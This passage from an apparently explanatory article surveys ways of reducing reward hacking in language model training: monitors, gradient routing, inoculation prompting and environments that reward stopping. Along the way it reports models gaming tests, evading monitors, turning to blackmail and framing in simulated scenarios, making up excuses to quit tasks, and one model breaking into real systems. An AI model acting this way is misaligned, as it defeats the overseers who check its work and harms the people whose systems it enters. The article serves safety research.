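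A developer therefore can't choose a monitor by its accuracy before training alone. Larger or more frequent penalties aren't a simple fix either, because Wong and colleagues found that stronger interventions suppressed more hacking but were also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. Including easier problems in training reduced hacking with or without a monitor, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often. In two other environments, on medical advice and short biographies, better-designed monitors did in some cases keep hacking at the level measured before training.

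The execution-based penalty may have succeeded in Tencent's experiment because a program that works only by reading the stored answers will fail in a clean sandbox without them, whatever its comments say. Execution checks are therefore a sensible basis for penalizing hacks such as editing the test files. They are much less useful when the hack exploits a rubric or a test that checks too little, because detecting the hack then requires judging whether the work is right.

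Gradient routing uses the detector without penalizing the hacks it finds. It confines updates from suspicious attempts to a set of removable parameters. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that deleting those parameters can also remove hacks that the detector missed. This works if training the removable parameters on detected hacks also makes them produce undetected ones, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn. According to Ward and colleagues, the method can fail when the detected and undetected hacks are too different. So far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

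### The case for general measures

Repair worked better in these experiments, but a developer in the middle of a run may have good reasons to try a penalty or a changed prompt first. Either can take effect at the next training step, and neither requires the developer to know where the model learned the hack. Repair also fixes only the flaws that the developer knows about. Tencent's system, for example, repaired an environment only after a check had flagged a hack there or in a similar one.

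Penalties offer only limited protection against unknown flaws, because they also depend on detecting the hack. Inoculation prompting and environments that teach a model to stop are meant to change what the model learns from hacks that nobody notices, so they are a more natural complement to repair.

### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

In inoculation prompting, a developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction permitting or requesting the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on example solutions that hacked their tests. Models trained with an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" mostly wrote proper solutions once the instruction was removed.

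Asking for a behavior during training makes a model less likely to learn it. Wichers and colleagues argue that if the prompt already makes the model hack, training puts little pressure on it to hack by default. Consistent with this, the instructions that most strongly brought out a behavior before training tended to be the best at preventing the model from learning it, although the correlation was noisy.

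Those experiments used fixed examples, but later ones found similar effects in reinforcement learning. Khalifa and Khan trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles with an exploitable test file and added a hint that pointed toward the exploit. The models used the exploit nearly every time during training and almost never after the hint was removed.

*Shallow Beliefs* tested whether inoculation, which uses prompts that describe hacking as acceptable, prevents hacking from leading to worse behavior. Llama-3.3-70B learned to hack by training on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Without inoculation, it also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. With inoculation, it still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to. Patching the environment prevented both the hacking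 and the wider misalignment.

This works only if the wording is present during training. *Shallow Beliefs* also tried teaching the model in advance that hacking is acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model appeared to adopt this view, but after learning to hack it became more misaligned than a model with no inoculation.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* cites a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Wichers and colleagues note that developers must know in advance which behavior they want to prevent, that the method sometimes made models more compliant with harmful requests, and that longer training could weaken its effect. A broad instruction that permits any kind of hack might help with unknown flaws, but its effect on a hack nobody anticipated is harder to predict.

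A bigger worry is that inoculation may hide bad behavior instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but could become misaligned when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even harmless prompts of a similar form, or prompts with the opposite meaning, could trigger this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a variant that uses an invented word as the cue. Negating the instruction often still brought out the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when the model's internal representations of them resemble that of the original instruction.

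This could matter for coding tools, because a user who writes "just get the tests to pass" isn't asking for a hack, but the request closely resembles an inoculation prompt. None of these papers tests that exact case in a deployed product, so the risk is not established and still needs to be checked.

The problem may be smaller in production training. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misalignment, though still some, when the model learned from its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning. Both conditions are likely in large reinforcement learning runs.

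Adding good training data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt required answers formatted as Python text. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples also left misalignment that coding cues could trigger. A developer who hopes that the sound environments in a suite will offset the flawed ones, or that later training will correct the model, should at least test it with prompts that resemble the flawed environments.

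Inoculation also does not fix the grader. If a hack is the easiest way to pass a task, the model will practice the hack instead of the skill the task was meant to teach, and the instruction may make it find the hack sooner. Inoculation therefore makes most sense as a safeguard against hacks that other measures miss, which is roughly how Anthropic describes its own use.

### Environments that reward stopping

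Anthropic also trains its models on environments built to teach them to respect limits. In one example it gives, an ordinary task is made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. In an accidentally impossible task, by contrast, only a hack earns reward.

Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Claude Mythos 5. It wasn't sure they were good, and weak evidence suggested they made the model lazier. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and a second without them, and the second also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

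Mythos 5 was later responsible for the most serious of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It also no longer believes the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness.

This can't be determined from the original comparison because the two versions differed in more than one way. Anthropic therefore took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it with a broader set of these environments. It scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 on biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios.

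| Model | Average biased reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Continued as the released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

Both models improved after the checkpoint, but the one with more alignment environments improved about twice as much. This result is encouraging, and it comes from conditions much closer to production than Tencent's experiment. But the comparison covers only two continuations of one run, and the released model's penalty on clarifying questions may explain part of the gap. It also measures how models justify crossing boundaries in simulated scenarios, not how often they special-case tests.

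These environments need good graders too. If the grader rewards stopping and every task is impossible, a model can earn full reward by always giving up. This concern is realistic, because Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's ordinary training found that the model had made up an excuse to quit in 18.6% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning. One remedy is to pair each blocked task with a solvable version that looks the same until the model reaches the obstacle. A model that always stops or always pushes on then fails one task in every pair.

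Exploitable graders elsewhere in the suite can also undermine training against hacking. The impossible integral task rewards special-casing but not honestly reporting the faulty test. A model trained on tasks like this one and on the alignment environments receives opposite rewards for the same decision. If the alignment environments are easy to recognize, the model may learn to stop hacking only in those.
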